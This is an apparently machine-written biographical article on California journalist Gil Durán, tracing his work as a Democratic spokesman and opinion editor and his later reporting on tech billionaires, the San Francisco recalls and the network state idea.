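# Gil Durán: from political spokesman to critic of Silicon Valley power

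## Reporter, then spokesman for California Democrats, 1998 to 2018

Gil Durán (born 1976) is a California journalist who writes about the political ambitions of technology billionaires. He publishes a newsletter, The Nerd Reich, and released a book with the same title in August 2026. Much of his work concerns the network state, a proposal by the investor Balaji Srinivasan that online communities led by technology founders should acquire territory and become self-governing countries. Durán came to the subject late, after spending about a decade as a spokesman for Democratic politicians in California and then running the opinion pages of two newspapers.

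Durán has worked as a press secretary, who answers reporters on a politician's behalf, and as a communications director, who plans what the politician says in public. In a small office, one person does both jobs. He has also been an editorial page editor, or opinion editor, who runs a newspaper's opinion section and its unsigned editorials, separately from its news reporting.

### From the Mercury News to Oakland City Hall

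Durán traces his interest in newspapers to the fifth grade. In *It's all AI and bots and space travel*, an interview from the week his book appeared, he told Benson that he won an essay contest in his local paper, the Tulare Advance-Register, with a piece about his mother. The paper also ran a short feature on his family, and he noticed that everybody suddenly knew who he was. In middle school he wrote an editorial criticizing the principal, and he says the school threw him out for it.

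Durán graduated from DePauw University in 1998, according to *Gil Durán*, a biography from his publisher, Simon & Schuster, and started that year at the San Jose Mercury News, Silicon Valley's daily paper. He wrote there mostly between 1998 and 2001, with a break for travel. Then the technology bust sharply reduced the advertising that paid for newspapers, and he spent two years in blue-collar jobs. By 2003 he was mopping floors in a building in West Oakland.

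That year, Durán met Jerry Brown at a dinner party through a mutual friend. Brown had been governor of California from 1975 to 1983, had run for president three times, and was now mayor of Oakland. Durán went to work for him at City Hall. He told the story in Frontline's *Gil Duran* (2024), a long interview for the PBS documentary series, and called his entry into politics "completely accidental." The dinner party story comes from Durán himself, but there is separate evidence for the job. *Governor Brown Announces Appointments* (2011), a press release from the Office of the Governor of California, lists him as an aide and press secretary to the mayor from 2004 to 2007. The two accounts are consistent if some months passed between the dinner and the job.

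Brown left City Hall in January 2007 to become California's attorney general. That March, Thomas Peele and Heather MacDonald of the MediaNews chain reported that public records from his time as mayor were missing and that two former aides, Durán and David Grenell, had removed files from the office. The Oakland Focus blog post *Record Missing From Oakland Mayor Jerry Brown's Adminstration* (2007) reproduces their article. California law required approval from the city attorney or the council before anyone disposed of records less than two years old. Durán said he had asked the public records coordinator in the city attorney's office and she had given him permission to purge files. Her superior, Mark Morodomi, said that she recalled no such conversation and that nobody in the office had approved any disposal.

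Both aides also said they believed copies existed elsewhere in the city bureaucracy. Terry Francke, a lawyer for an open-government group, replied that officials are not allowed to throw away records on that assumption. City staff then found some of Brown's emails, going back to 2004, and a binder of his appointments to city boards, so the aides' belief had some basis. But nobody could establish what the discarded files had contained. Brown's spokesman at the state justice department said he had looked into the matter and believed no crime had occurred. The columnist Allen-Taylor (2007), in *Wading Through the Mess Left Behind by Oakland's Mad Hatter*, pointed out that anyone who wanted a legal ruling on the former mayor's records would naturally go to the attorney general, who was now Brown. The coverage did not settle whether Durán had permission, which he claimed and the city attorney's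 office disputed.

### Los Angeles and Washington

When Brown moved to the attorney general's office, Durán instead became press secretary to Antonio Villaraigosa, Los Angeles's first Latino mayor in more than a century, serving from 2007 to 2008. He then worked in Washington as communications director for Dianne Feinstein, the senior US senator from California, until 2010.

Part of Durán's work was to answer questions about Feinstein's wealthy husband and friends. In April 2009 The Washington Times (2009) published his reply to a front-page story by its reporter Chuck Neubauer. Feinstein had introduced a bill to provide $25 billion for foreclosure relief and had written in support of a plan by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The agency awarded a contract to advise on selling foreclosed properties to CB Richard Ellis, whose chairman was her husband,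 Richard Blum. Neubauer suggested a connection and called it unusual for a senator outside the banking committee to take up such a bill.

Durán answered the second point by listing six other bills Feinstein had introduced on subjects outside her committees, from toy safety to Burmese sanctions. To explain the timing of her letter, he wrote that she was responding to a front-page Los Angeles Times article about the agency's plan, which he had shown her that same day. He added that neither she nor Blum had known of the company's bid, and that she learned of the contract only when Neubauer called Durán in January. Readers could check the bills and the article, but they had to trust Durán on the most important point, what the couple had known.

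A similar question came up in December, after Stewart Resnick, a farmer with 118,000 acres of orchards, wrote to Feinstein to object to federal limits on pumping water from the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta that were meant to protect fish. Resnick, his wife and his executives had given her $29,000 over two decades. She then asked two cabinet secretaries to re-examine the science, and the administration agreed, as ProPublica reported in *After Donor’s Letter, Sen. Feinstein Supports Study That Could Delay Fish-Protection Plan* (2009), drawing on an investigation by California Watch. Durán, who would later criticize billionaires' influence on government, was then her spokesman. He said that Feinstein had acted on what she believed to be the best policy and that "no other factors play a role in her decisions." The order of events does not prove that the donations influenced her, and $29,000 is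 a small sum in a senator's career.

### The governor's spokesman

Brown won back the governorship in 2010 and brought Durán to Sacramento in January 2011 as press secretary, a job that paid $147,900 a year. In *Brown draws from different eras to fill key staff positions*, York (2011) counted him among the people Brown had gathered at several stages of his long career.

The first fight was over the budget. Brown wanted voters to decide on taxes in a special election, but he needed the agreement of Republican legislators, who asked for changes to pensions, regulation and spending in return. In March, when they sent over a longer list, Durán accused them of trying to "ram through an agenda" in a state where Democrats held the governorship and both houses, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California budget* (2011). He also asked them to "be reasonable." In late June, with the fiscal year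 about to begin and no deal in sight, he told a radio station, "The Republicans in Sacramento are basically moronic." He added that they "aren't smart enough to write reforms" and that Brown's staff had to do the drafting for them. Goldmacher (2011), in *Jerry Brown’s office calls Republicans ‘basically moronic’*, read the insult as a sign that talks had already collapsed. That seems right, since a spokesman who still expected to need Republican votes would be unlikely to say this.

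Durán was as quick to answer reporters. In May 2012 Brown defended California on television as "not some tired country of Europe," and Dan Walters, a columnist at The Sacramento Bee, tweeted that it might be a tired American state. "No, it's just you that's tired, Dan," Durán replied. He had also sent a picture of a crying baby to the author of a critical tweet. The Bee covered the quarrel, and Durán dismissed it as "a little joshing," according to York (2012), in *Twitter feud erupts between Jerry Brown press shop, columnist*.

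Aides elsewhere had started doing the same thing, some of them more harshly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critiquing statehouse reporters 140 characters at a time* (2012) discussed Durán alongside Florida Governor Rick Scott's spokesman, Brian Burgess, who had publicly accused a Miami Herald reporter of caring little for the facts. David Perlmutter, a journalism professor at the University of Iowa, said in the article that such exchanges had always happened in back rooms and bars, and that Twitter just made them public. In 2018 Durán was opinion editor of the newspaper Walters had written for.

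Brown ran a lean office. The Los Angeles Times' *Staff changes in offing for Jerry Brown administration* reported that he boasted of cutting its costs by a quarter and that his staff were often visibly harried. In February 2013, after weeks of rumor, Durán announced that he was leaving to work for Kamala Harris, the state's attorney general. He had now worked for Feinstein, Villaraigosa, Brown and Harris. The Los Angeles Times' *Jerry Brown’s press secretary announces his resignation* noted that people in Sacramento often named Harris and Villaraigosa as possible successors to Brown or Feinstein.

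### Five months with Kamala Harris

Harris had won her office very narrowly in 2010, and few Californians outside San Francisco knew much about her. Durán became her communications director and senior adviser. On paper the move was a step down from the governor's office, and an acquaintance told him so. He replied that Harris was the future. He has said that he wanted to help someone near the start of a career after years with older, well-known politicians. He also said that the person who recruited him described Harris as "an unfinished project."

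The job interview was unlike any Durán had had. Harris and her staff sat along one side of a large table with him on the other, and he told Shapiro (2024) of NPR that it was like being on the witness stand. Soon after he started, President Barack Obama told a fundraiser that Harris was the best-looking attorney general in the country, and Durán had to manage the international fuss that followed. Harris responded that she and Obama were friends and that she knew what he meant, and the story passed. Durán and the rest of her staff also worked to make Harris a leading figure on same-sex marriage, because they expected her to run for governor against Gavin Newsom, who had declared it legal in San Francisco when he was mayor.

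He left after five months. In both interviews, he mainly complains that Harris took too long over decisions he thought she could have made quickly, studying each question from every side as a lawyer would. He says she then became frustrated when she felt unprepared for a press conference or a meeting, and he did not always see why that was the staff's fault. He found the atmosphere unpleasant and the office dysfunctional in some ways. He also calls his colleagues there the smartest people he has ever worked with, and he credits Harris with a gift for attracting them.

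As district attorney of San Francisco, Harris had refused to seek the death penalty for a man who killed a police officer, and Feinstein rebuked her for it at the officer's funeral. Durán thinks the experience made Harris cautious by teaching her that a firm position can become dangerous very fast. He also faults her for taking no position on Proposition 47, a ballot measure that changed the sentencing rules for a range of crimes. That vote came in 2014, after he had stopped working for her, so he was judging her from outside. He conceded to Frontline that her silence later spared her a good deal of blame.

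Durán's account is open to some question. He gave both interviews in July 2024, as Harris began her run for president, and said in both that he hoped she would win, though he had already written columns criticizing her. His account is general because he has declined to describe particular incidents. But Shapiro noted that many former employees had complained anonymously of their frustrations and that Durán was one of the few to speak under his own name, so the trouble was probably not only a clash between two people.

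Durán told Frontline that almost all the politicians he had worked for, not just Harris, would strike people as not very nice behind the scenes, because their staff absorb the pressure they are under. He had once seen Brown looking meditative on the cover of a Buddhist magazine, but in the office Brown was "more like the Tasmanian devil." Feinstein was tough as well, but Durán thought she was a superb manager whose demands came from a sense of order. By contrast, he said he could not work out what doing the job well for Harris would involve.

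### Consulting and FrameLab

After working for Harris, Durán did what he calls the quiet, well-paid work that people do when they leave politics. He was a senior vice president at Fenton Communications, a public relations firm, where he worked on climate change, and then a senior adviser at NextGen America, a political group founded by the investor Tom Steyer. An undated biography from RMI, an energy research organization, lists both posts.

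He also co-founded a communications firm, FrameLab, and launched a podcast of the same name about language, politics and the brain, according to Media Moves, a trade site. His partner on the podcast was George Lakoff, a linguist from the University of California, Berkeley, whose book *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004) had made many Democrats think about framing. Lakoff argues that people understand politics through frames, which are mental structures that come with roles and expectations. A word or phrase calls up the whole frame, so whoever chooses the wording influences which facts seem to matter before anyone has argued about them.

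Durán discussed an example from the 2024 presidential race with Frontline. Donald Trump had complained in a speech that his opponents were framing the contest as "the prosecutor versus the criminal." Harris had been a prosecutor, and a New York jury had convicted Trump of felonies that May. Voters could also have seen the race as one between a vice president and a former president, and might then have compared the two administrations on prices or immigration. Framing it as prosecutor against criminal made it a kind of trial, with voters as the jury judging Trump's conduct. In Lakoff's view, Trump's complaint did not help him either, because rejecting a frame out loud repeats it.

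Durán thought the phrase would be of limited help to Harris. It made "a great meme for Twitter," he said, but most voters would want something to hope for. He advised her to stand for freedom and avoid a debate over policy. The advice reflects his belief that much of politics works through words and images, which affect people more deeply than policy programs do. He left the FrameLab firm in December 2018, when The Sacramento Bee hired him, but he still publishes a newsletter under that name.

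Accounts of Durán's career differ on how long he was away from newspapers and what he did in that time. Simon & Schuster's biography says he advised politicians for ten years, which fits the period from the dinner party in 2003 to his departure from Harris's office in 2013. Media Moves says he spent fifteen years in communications, which extends the period to 2018 and includes his consulting. Durán told Benson that he "went into politics for 17 years," but seventeen years before 2018 is 2001, before he met Brown. That figure seems to cover the whole gap between the Mercury News and the Bee, including the two years of manual work. Ten years is the best of the three figures for his time in politicians' offices, though it is slightly too high if he started in 2004, as the governor's press release says.

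## Opinion editor in Sacramento and San Francisco, 2018 to 2023

### Return to newspapers

Durán was working as a consultant and was in Paris in December 2018 when someone at The Sacramento Bee called to ask whether he would return to journalism as editorial page editor. The job meant a "massive, massive pay cut," he told Benson, but he flew straight to Sacramento to take it. He also gave a political reason at the time, saying in a statement carried by Media Moves that Saudi agents' murder of Washington Post columnist Jamal Khashoggi that October had reminded him that "the pen is mightier than the sword." He knew that writing frankly about Democrats would end his career in Democratic politics.

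McClatchy, the chain that owned the Bee, put Durán in charge of opinion strategy at the Bee and the chain's four other California papers, in Fresno, Modesto, Merced and San Luis Obispo. The Bee's editorial board had recently had about eight members, but he had a staff of two, as he recalled in *How a ‘Good’ Billionaire Broke the LA Times Editorial Board*, an episode of his podcast. He assumed from the start that he would not stay long.

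In 2020 the hedge fund Chatham took over the company. Within a few weeks, Durán says, head office told the opinion pages to stop endorsing presidential candidates. He wrote a memo asking the company to wait until after that year's election, partly because nobody could be sure Donald Trump would leave office if he lost. He thought of quitting but told himself not to be dramatic, and began looking for another job. He now partly wishes he had quit.

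### Columns on Kamala Harris

Harris announced her first run for president in January 2019, a month after Durán started at the Bee. He had not liked her as a boss and had left her staff in 2013 after five unhappy months. Now his job was to assess her in print, a position he described to Frontline as "every employee's fantasy."

That is a clear conflict of interest. A former aide with a grievance may look for faults, and readers cannot easily tell whether a criticism comes from the public record or an old quarrel. Durán replies that his columns "are never rooted in my personal feelings" and that he offers a cold assessment of the facts.

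Durán was skeptical of Harris's campaign from the beginning. He thought the launch rally in Oakland was impressive but asked whether she could hold the campaign together. Her advisers never agreed on whether she should run as a tough prosecutor or as a progressive close to Bernie Sanders. Her sister was one of them, which Durán thought made it harder for anyone else to win an argument. By November, staff were leaking stories about the disorder to national newspapers. A week before Thanksgiving, Durán urged Harris to drop out. He also wrote a column about the collapse that ended, "You can't run a country if you can't run your campaign." She withdrew in early December.

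Writers who had never worked for Harris reached a similar verdict. George Skelton argued in *Kamala Harris should never have run for president* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) that she lacked a strategy and clear convictions, and he too complained that she had refused to take positions on ballot measures as attorney general. Walters, the columnist Durán had teased on Twitter in 2012, also called her campaign weak. The criticism therefore did not depend on a personal grudge, though Durán's experience did affect how he read events, as he half admits. He told Frontline that the leaked stories "had a familiar ring" and that he knew from them that the campaign was nearly over.

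Durán also argued in Kamala Harris's favor. After she withdrew from the presidential race, he wrote that there was a case for her as Joe Biden's running mate because she would balance the ticket. This surprised some readers, and Durán was a little surprised himself when Biden chose her. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, had publicly advised her to refuse the vice presidency because it would give her little power.

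During her first year in the job, reporters again heard complaints from her staff. Durán quoted Brown's warning in a column and told her to change how she ran the office or find people who could work with her as she was. He believes it is his most widely read column, and it made some people angry with him. He says he wrote such pieces knowing she would read them and hoping she would act on them. That is an odd purpose for a newspaper column, and closer to his earlier work as a political adviser.

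By July 2024, when Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Durán thought she had improved. He praised her speeches on abortion rights and noted that stories about her staff had stopped appearing. Republicans were repeating his line about running a country. He did not take it back, but he told Frontline that the election was a choice between democracy and dictatorship and that he would be "rooting for her success." His support rested mainly on his view of her opponent, so it did not contradict his earlier criticism.

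### The San Francisco Examiner

Durán left the Bee in the spring of 2021. On May 19, *Sacramento Bee appoints Breton editor of its editorial board* (Ahmed, 2021) cited a Politico report that the columnist Marcos Breton was taking over after Durán's departure. This timing fits Durán's own statement that he spent about two and a half years at the paper.

He then joined the San Francisco Examiner, again as editorial page editor. Clint Reilly had bought the paper from the Black Press chain in January 2021, according to Dirks Van Essen's *San Francisco Examiner’s Rich History Adds a Chapter*. Reilly had made his name as a political consultant, and his clients had included Dianne Feinstein, Durán's former employer. He helped her defeat an attempt to remove her as mayor in 1983, according to The Bold Italic's *Clint Reilly, Political Consultant and Newspaper Owner, Dies at 79*.

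Reilly spent money on the Examiner at first. In April 2021 Clint Reilly Communications (2021) announced several senior appointments, led by Carly Schwartz, an editor who had been running Google's internal news service. But he also closed the Examiner's sister paper, SF Weekly, and dismissed many people from both titles, including Saul Sugarman, the editor of The Bold Italic.

Durán says a good year of investment was followed by a decline. In his podcast he described a wealthy publisher who at first left him alone but later began deciding what he could write. Durán would joke that his rate for public relations was $500 an hour and that a publisher who wanted a journalist had to let him write what he liked. He said he was "gone from there in a year." He did not name the paper, but the description fits only the Examiner. Durán is the only source for the quarrel, and Reilly died in August 2026.

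The dates of this job are less certain than those of his previous one. Durán signed a column as the Examiner's editorial page editor in March 2022. A few months after the June 2022 vote on San Francisco's district attorney, a New Republic podcast introduced him only as a California journalist. He had probably left the Examiner by then, though a short introduction is weak evidence.

### Who paid for the recalls

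While Durán was changing newspapers, California held several recall elections. A recall is a vote, forced by petition, on removing an elected official before the term ends. In September 2021, about 62 percent of voters chose to keep Governor Gavin Newsom. In February 2022, San Francisco voters removed three school board members, Alison Collins, Gabriela López and Faauuga Moliga. That June, about 55 percent of voters in the city chose to remove the district attorney, Chesa Boudin, a former public defender who had promised to jail fewer people and to prosecute police brutality.

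The campaign against Newsom brought together business donors, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and some venture capitalists. *The rise of The Nerd Reich* (2026), from PIJI, an Australian group that supports public interest journalism, names the former Facebook executive Chamath Palihapitiya among the backers. It adds that Newsom also had billionaire supporters.

Supporters of the school board recall raised more than $1.9 million and opponents $86,000, according to San Francisco Chronicle figures cited by The Daily Beast. All 38 candidates in the city's four previous school board elections had together spent $1.05 million. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel and Apple, gave nearly $400,000. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive who had also helped fund the Newsom recall, gave $74,500, and the venture capitalist Garry Tan gave $25,099. Together, the three men gave about a quarter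 of the money raised for the recall. Mission Local listed another $238,800 from Neighbors for a Better San Francisco, a political action committee (PAC), which pools donations for campaigns.

The same committee spent nearly $4.8 million of the roughly $7 million that went into the campaign against Boudin, according to an analysis of city ethics filings by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. Brown Watch republished the analysis. The committee's two largest donors were Shorenstein Realty Services, a property company that gave $633,000, and the investor William Oberndorf, who gave just over $602,000. Salon's *“Trumpian” effort to recall San Francisco’s progressive district attorney* (2022) reported a higher figure for Oberndorf, at least $900,000. According to Capital & Main, Oberndorf is a Republican billionaire who co-founded a school-choice group with Betsy DeVos, Trump's first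 education secretary.

The combination of donors puzzled Durán. He told KQED's *Do Silicon Valley Billionaires Want to End Democracy?* (2026) that he had never in his career seen venture capitalists "who claimed to be Democrats" join a Republican billionaire to remove four progressives. In his view, people usually reserve recalls for crime or corruption, and he saw neither here. He wondered why these investors were so right-wing and why they would spend so much on dividing a city.

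The records support part of this. The tech investors and Oberndorf's committee both paid for the school board recall. But most of the committee's money against Boudin came from property and finance, so "Silicon Valley" is too narrow a name for the donors as a group. California law also doesn't require misconduct for a recall, and voters removed Governor Gray Davis in 2003 mostly because they were unhappy with how he had governed.

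### The voters' own reasons

A simpler explanation for the San Francisco results is that many residents were angry with the officials they removed. In January 2021, with schools still closed by the pandemic, the school board voted to take Abraham Lincoln's name off a school. It also ended merit-based admission at Lowell, a selective high school with a mostly Asian student body, and then old tweets by Collins about Asian Americans came to light. In a poll that May, 71 percent of respondents viewed the board negatively and 10 percent positively, Education Next reported. Volunteers were already collecting signatures, and the venture capitalists became major donors when small donations weren't enough.

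It is hard to attribute the size of the defeat to advertising. Education Next's *School Board Shakeup in San Francisco* notes that voters removed López by three to one in a city where 86 percent had chosen Biden. López blamed white supremacists and their allies, but San Francisco has far too few Republicans to produce that margin. Spending was also lopsided partly because the board was unpopular, since few people will pay to defend officials whom most of the city dislikes. The money probably mattered most during the petition drive, when it helped the parents get their question onto the ballot.

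Boudin's case is a closer call. He had won in 2019 with only 36 percent of first choices under ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Mission Local predicted in 2021 that he would lose if the recall became a simple vote on him, and doubted that voters would care about venture capitalists' donations. Many of his critics were liberals. An article excerpted in Hot Air's *The people vs. Chesa Boudin* (2022) presented Brooke Jenkins, a prosecutor who supported treatment programs and shorter sentences, as the most persuasive of them. Pirate Wires, a tech-friendly publication, credited both recalls to parents, Asian American residents and local activists, with help from a small part of the tech world.

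However, many of the neighborhoods with the largest Black and Latino populations were among the least supportive of removing Boudin. Some of the advertising was also misleading. In one advertisement, a man said he had closed his shop because of drug dealing, but a reporter found that it had shut before Boudin's election, according to The Nation's *Fear & Loathing in San Francisco*. Mission Local (2024) found that the recall side outspent Boudin's defenders by about two to one. The final margin was ten points, so heavy spending could plausibly have decided the result, which it could not have done in the school board recall.

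### What Durán wrote at the time

On March 14, three months before the recall vote, Durán's Examiner column *‘Chesa Boudin Derangement Syndrome’ grips S.F. politics* (2022) correctly predicted that Boudin would lose. The main reason he gave was that Boudin was a "perfect scapegoat for our collective dissatisfaction with life in the 21st century," whom people blamed for crime trends that had begun before he took office.

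Durán went through the Examiner's archives and found that earlier district attorneys had faced the same complaints as Boudin. Harris had accused her predecessor of running a dysfunctional office, and the police union later accused her of hurting police morale. He cited figures from Boudin's office showing charges in more than 75 percent of felony drug arrests. A recent poll had also found that 65 percent of Californians thought crime had risen where they lived, a statewide worry that one city's prosecutor could hardly have caused. But Durán acknowledged that Boudin had made mistakes and would face a broad base of disaffected residents.

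The column gives only a few lines to money. Durán wrote that wealthy donors were taking a growing interest in "manipulating The City's politics," and he named Oberndorf, whose donations the Examiner had covered the month before. He did not mention Sacks, Tan, venture capital or the tech industry. This fits his later recollection that he could not yet identify what was wrong. He may also have left them out for another reason: he told PIJI that he had felt unable to keep public watch on tech politics while he worked for a San Francisco newspaper.

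Two years later, he focused on the donors. In his newsletter piece *Tech Authoritarians of San Francisco* (2024), he wrote that "tech oligarchs" were spending millions to push the city toward Republican politics and hoped to repeat the method elsewhere. By then he saw the recalls as an early part of a larger campaign rather than an odd local episode. His view changed partly because of a phrase he had heard from Tan during the recalls. Durán said in KQED's *‘Nerd Reich’ Author Gil Duran on the Tech Authoritarian Movement* that Tan would occasionally mention something called the "network state," and that he hadn't paid it much attention at first.

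## The Nerd Reich as newsletter, podcast and book, 2024 to 2026

### From Twitter threads to The New Republic

Durán learned about the network state from Emily Mills, a local activist who posted long Twitter threads about it. The idea seemed a little weird to him, and he told Benson that people learn to stay away from weird things. Then he came across a review of a book by the historian Quinn Slobodian, stopped partway through to order the book, and read it in a day. After that he believed the network state was real.

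The book was *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), which Durán quoted at length in his first article on the subject. Slobodian's history covers tax havens, free ports and other zones where a country's usual rules do not apply. It covers the network state only briefly, but it gave Durán a way to understand the idea. Investors had long used such zones to escape taxes and regulation, and some now hoped to escape elections too.

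After a month of research, Durán pitched the story to several editors. Only Jason Linkins of The New Republic, a liberal magazine, replied, and he asked when he could have the first piece. The story grew into a series of five.

The New Republic's *The People of Solano County Versus the Next Tech-Billionaire Dystopia*, published around the turn of 2024, covered California Forever, a city that a group of billionaires wanted to build on 60,000 acres of farmland north of San Francisco. Their company had spent five years secretly buying $900 million of land, then sued some owners who held out. Durán suspected that the backers wanted a network state. One of them, Michael Moritz, had told potential investors in 2017 that new forms of governance could be part of the project, and a speaker at Srinivasan's 2023 conference had shown a picture of the planned city. The company replied that it had nothing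 to do with the conference and that the speaker had used the picture without permission.

Durán gave the denial little weight because the company had been evasive before. But a slide in someone else's talk is weak evidence of the builders' plans, and he raised the connection only as a suspicion. He also dated Srinivasan's book *The Network State* to 2020, though it came out in 2022. He has said that he was learning much of the subject as he went.

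### Garry Tan's "parallel" institutions

In February 2024 Durán wrote about Garry Tan, the recall donor, who now ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator. Durán's New Republic article *The Tech Plutocrats Dreaming of a Right-Wing San Francisco* opens on a Friday night that January, when Tan got drunk and adapted a Tupac Shakur lyric to wish death on seven of the city's supervisors on X, formerly Twitter. Some of the supervisors then received death threats in the mail, and Tan deleted the posts and apologized.

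The more important evidence was a talk Tan gave at the same 2023 Network State Conference. He said his side already had "parallel media" in Musk's Twitter, and had got it by building rather than voting. He wanted to replace "the unelected parts of the system as well" with parallel schools, nonprofits and unions. He called this a possible recipe for a "tech political machine" and said if it worked in San Francisco, it would work everywhere. Durán told PIJI that remarks like these made him realize the problem ran deeper than the recalls.

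Durán thought Tan was trying to capture an existing city in that November's elections instead of founding a new one, a strategy related to the network state. Tan and his allies had promised to spend up to $15 million on local races. They called their politics moderate, but Durán thought "reactionary" was often a better word because they wanted more money for the police, jail for homeless drug users and far more surveillance cameras.

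Tan's talk is good evidence of his ambition, since he described it himself to a friendly audience. The right-wing label is harder to defend. These policies alone don't justify it, since many San Francisco Democrats also wanted tougher policing, as the vote against Boudin had shown. Durán supported the label partly by tracing who had worked for whom. Tan, for example, was an early employee of Palantir, a company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel that sells data-analysis software to armies, police and intelligence agencies. Such connections show that these men moved in the same circles, but not that they shared a plan.

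### Parallel Mirror becomes The Nerd Reich

Early in 2024 Durán also started a newsletter, Parallel Mirror, for observations that did not fit a magazine article. The launch post is undated, but he was already publishing about two months after Tan's outburst, so he must have begun by around the end of March. Both words of the title also appear in the Tan article, where Durán compared Tan's parallel institutions to the "mirror world," the writer Naomi Klein's term for politics that turns things into their opposites.

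In the launch post, *Into the parallel mirror* (2024), Durán promised to analyze propaganda and moral framing in that year's Bay Area elections, drawing on his work with Lakoff. He intended the newsletter to be the "journal" part of his journalism and did not expect many readers. He had spent much of the previous year in newspaper archives and had come to think that a clear record of events was worth more than clicks.

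His article on Srinivasan changed that in late April. *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”*, in The New Republic, described a plan that Srinivasan had laid out on a podcast in 2023. People in tech (Srinivasan's "Gray tribe") would join with Republicans ("Reds") to push Democrats ("Blues") out of San Francisco. Crooks and Liars (2024), a liberal blog, carried an excerpt on April 27, and the piece spread widely. For several days people threatened Durán with lawsuits and accused him of making the story up, although he had linked to the videos.

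During the uproar, someone from the cryptocurrency business sent him a message. Durán recalled in Democracy Now!'s *The Nerd Reich* (2026) that it read, "we've been calling these guys 'the Nerd Reich' for years." He found that nobody was using the name, and by late July he had given it to his newsletter in place of one he called boring. He likes to point out that the comparison with Nazi Germany came from the billionaires' own peers, but he has not named the person, and a single message can't show how common the nickname was. Durán still chose to use it, and after his years with Lakoff he knew the power of a name.

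Tan and Srinivasan wanted to know who was paying Durán, according to the journalist Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, excerpted in Lit Hub as *How Silicon Valley Became a Center of Reactionary Anti-Democratic Politics*. Tan, who had called Durán a "parasite," asked the question on X. When a local writer, Susan Dyer Reynolds, suggested that the money came from George Soros, the billionaire who funds many liberal causes, Tan replied, "Interesting." Srinivasan drew a chart full of arrows to show a web of influence behind Durán.

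Silverman wrote that there was no connection to Soros. Durán told him that the newsletter had three paid subscribers at the time. Reynolds, however, was receiving money from Neighbors for a Better San Francisco, the committee that had spent millions to remove Boudin. Silverman has also written for The New Republic, so he is not a complete outsider, but Tan and Srinivasan offered only speculation. Durán denies the charge and told PIJI he finds it "hilarious." He added that he is proud of not making much money because it shows that a writer can challenge billionaires without a rich backer.

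### Vance joins the ticket

In July 2024 Donald Trump chose JD Vance, a senator from Ohio, as his running mate. Durán's article about him, *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas*, appeared in The New Republic on July 22. It follows Vance's career from 2011, when he heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School and wrote to him afterward. Vance later worked at an investment firm Thiel had co-founded, then started his own with money from Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Thiel spent $15 million on Vance's 2022 Senate campaign and persuaded Trump to endorse him.

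Durán traced Vance's ideas to Curtis Yarvin, a software developer and blogger who argues for replacing democracy with a kind of corporate dictatorship. Yarvin had proposed purging the federal workforce under the slogan "Retire All Government Employees." In a 2021 podcast interview, Vance said Trump should "fire every single midlevel bureaucrat," replace them with loyalists and defy any court that tried to stop him.

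In the same interview, Vance named Yarvin as someone who had written about these things, in a clip that Democracy Now! later played. That is stronger evidence of Yarvin's influence than the resemblance between their ideas, since many conservatives want a smaller civil service. Durán went further and called Vance "a Thiel creation." The record shows that Thiel made Vance's career possible, but not that he supplied all of Vance's opinions. Durán acknowledged that Vance had not endorsed Yarvin's plan to break countries into company-run territories.

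Durán had expected these ideas to become a national danger in five or ten years. Now a man who had cited Yarvin might be vice president within months, which gave readers outside California a reason to care about Thiel's circle. Durán posted a long thread on X and adapted it for The Nerd Reich (2024), where he welcomed hundreds of subscribers who had joined overnight. Reporters were calling him about Harris in the same weeks, but he wrote in *Kamala Harris vs. The Nerd Reich of Silicon Valley* (2024) that he would much rather talk about the billionaires. He did so on NPR's On Point, and afterward told his readers about two mistakes he had made on the air.

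Durán told Fresh Air in *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (2026) that journalists who had known him for decades did not mention his work to him, even when it went viral. He began to wonder whether he was exaggerating. After Trump won and technology executives gathered around him, Durán concluded that he had instead been early.

### How he works and what he earns

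Most of Durán's evidence is public. He reads the essays, books, speeches and podcast appearances of the people he writes about and quotes them at length. He also relies on academics and on other newsletter writers who noticed the same things before he did. For his book he asked all the main figures for interviews, and most never answered. Yarvin refused an interview but sent many long emails, some flattering and some insulting, and tried to draw Durán into a public debate. Durán told Fresh Air that Yarvin stopped writing when he realized that the emails were serving as the interview.

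Anyone can check a quotation from a public speech, which helps when a writer's subjects accuse him of inventing things. But people say things in public for effect, and readers cannot tell from a speech whether it led to a later decision. Interviews might help with both problems if Durán's subjects would give them. Durán does not aim to be neutral, and told PIJI that a journalist who is neutral about fascism "becomes a fascist journalist."

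At first, a magazine might offer Durán a few hundred dollars for what could be months of research, and he covered the difference with his own money. He told Benson that he sometimes wondered whether he was having a midlife crisis, since he could have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars advising people on press releases.

By early August 2026, the newsletter had 10,000 subscribers, 800 of them paying, and the podcast had almost 26,000 on YouTube, according to PIJI. Durán earns nothing from advertising, and he doubts any company would want its logo beside attacks on billionaires. Most of the subscription money goes to his podcast producer. If he kept it as a salary, he says, he would earn less than he did straight out of college in 1998. He has been living on savings and a book advance, and he admits this can't last.

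### The podcast and the book

The podcast began on March 12, 2025, with an episode on the network state, according to the episode list in Podm8's *The Nerd Reich with Gil Duran*. Early episodes covered David Sacks, the recall donor who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and billionaires' influence on journalism. In June the guests were Karen Hao, a journalist who had written a book about OpenAI, and Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who had turned against the company. Slobodian appeared in February 2026 on the episode *You Don't Need Democracy If You Don't Have People*, about two years after his book had helped start Durán's research.

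Durán was writing his own book by then. Only one literary agent, Caroline Eisenmann, had answered his queries. The publisher gave him about ten months, a short time for a first book, and he had to follow the news while writing about the past. He had an outline but did not know where the story would end. In the second draft he put the events in chronological order. Around that time, Thiel was giving a series of lectures on the Antichrist, and Durán made them the subject of his last chapter.

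### Banned from X

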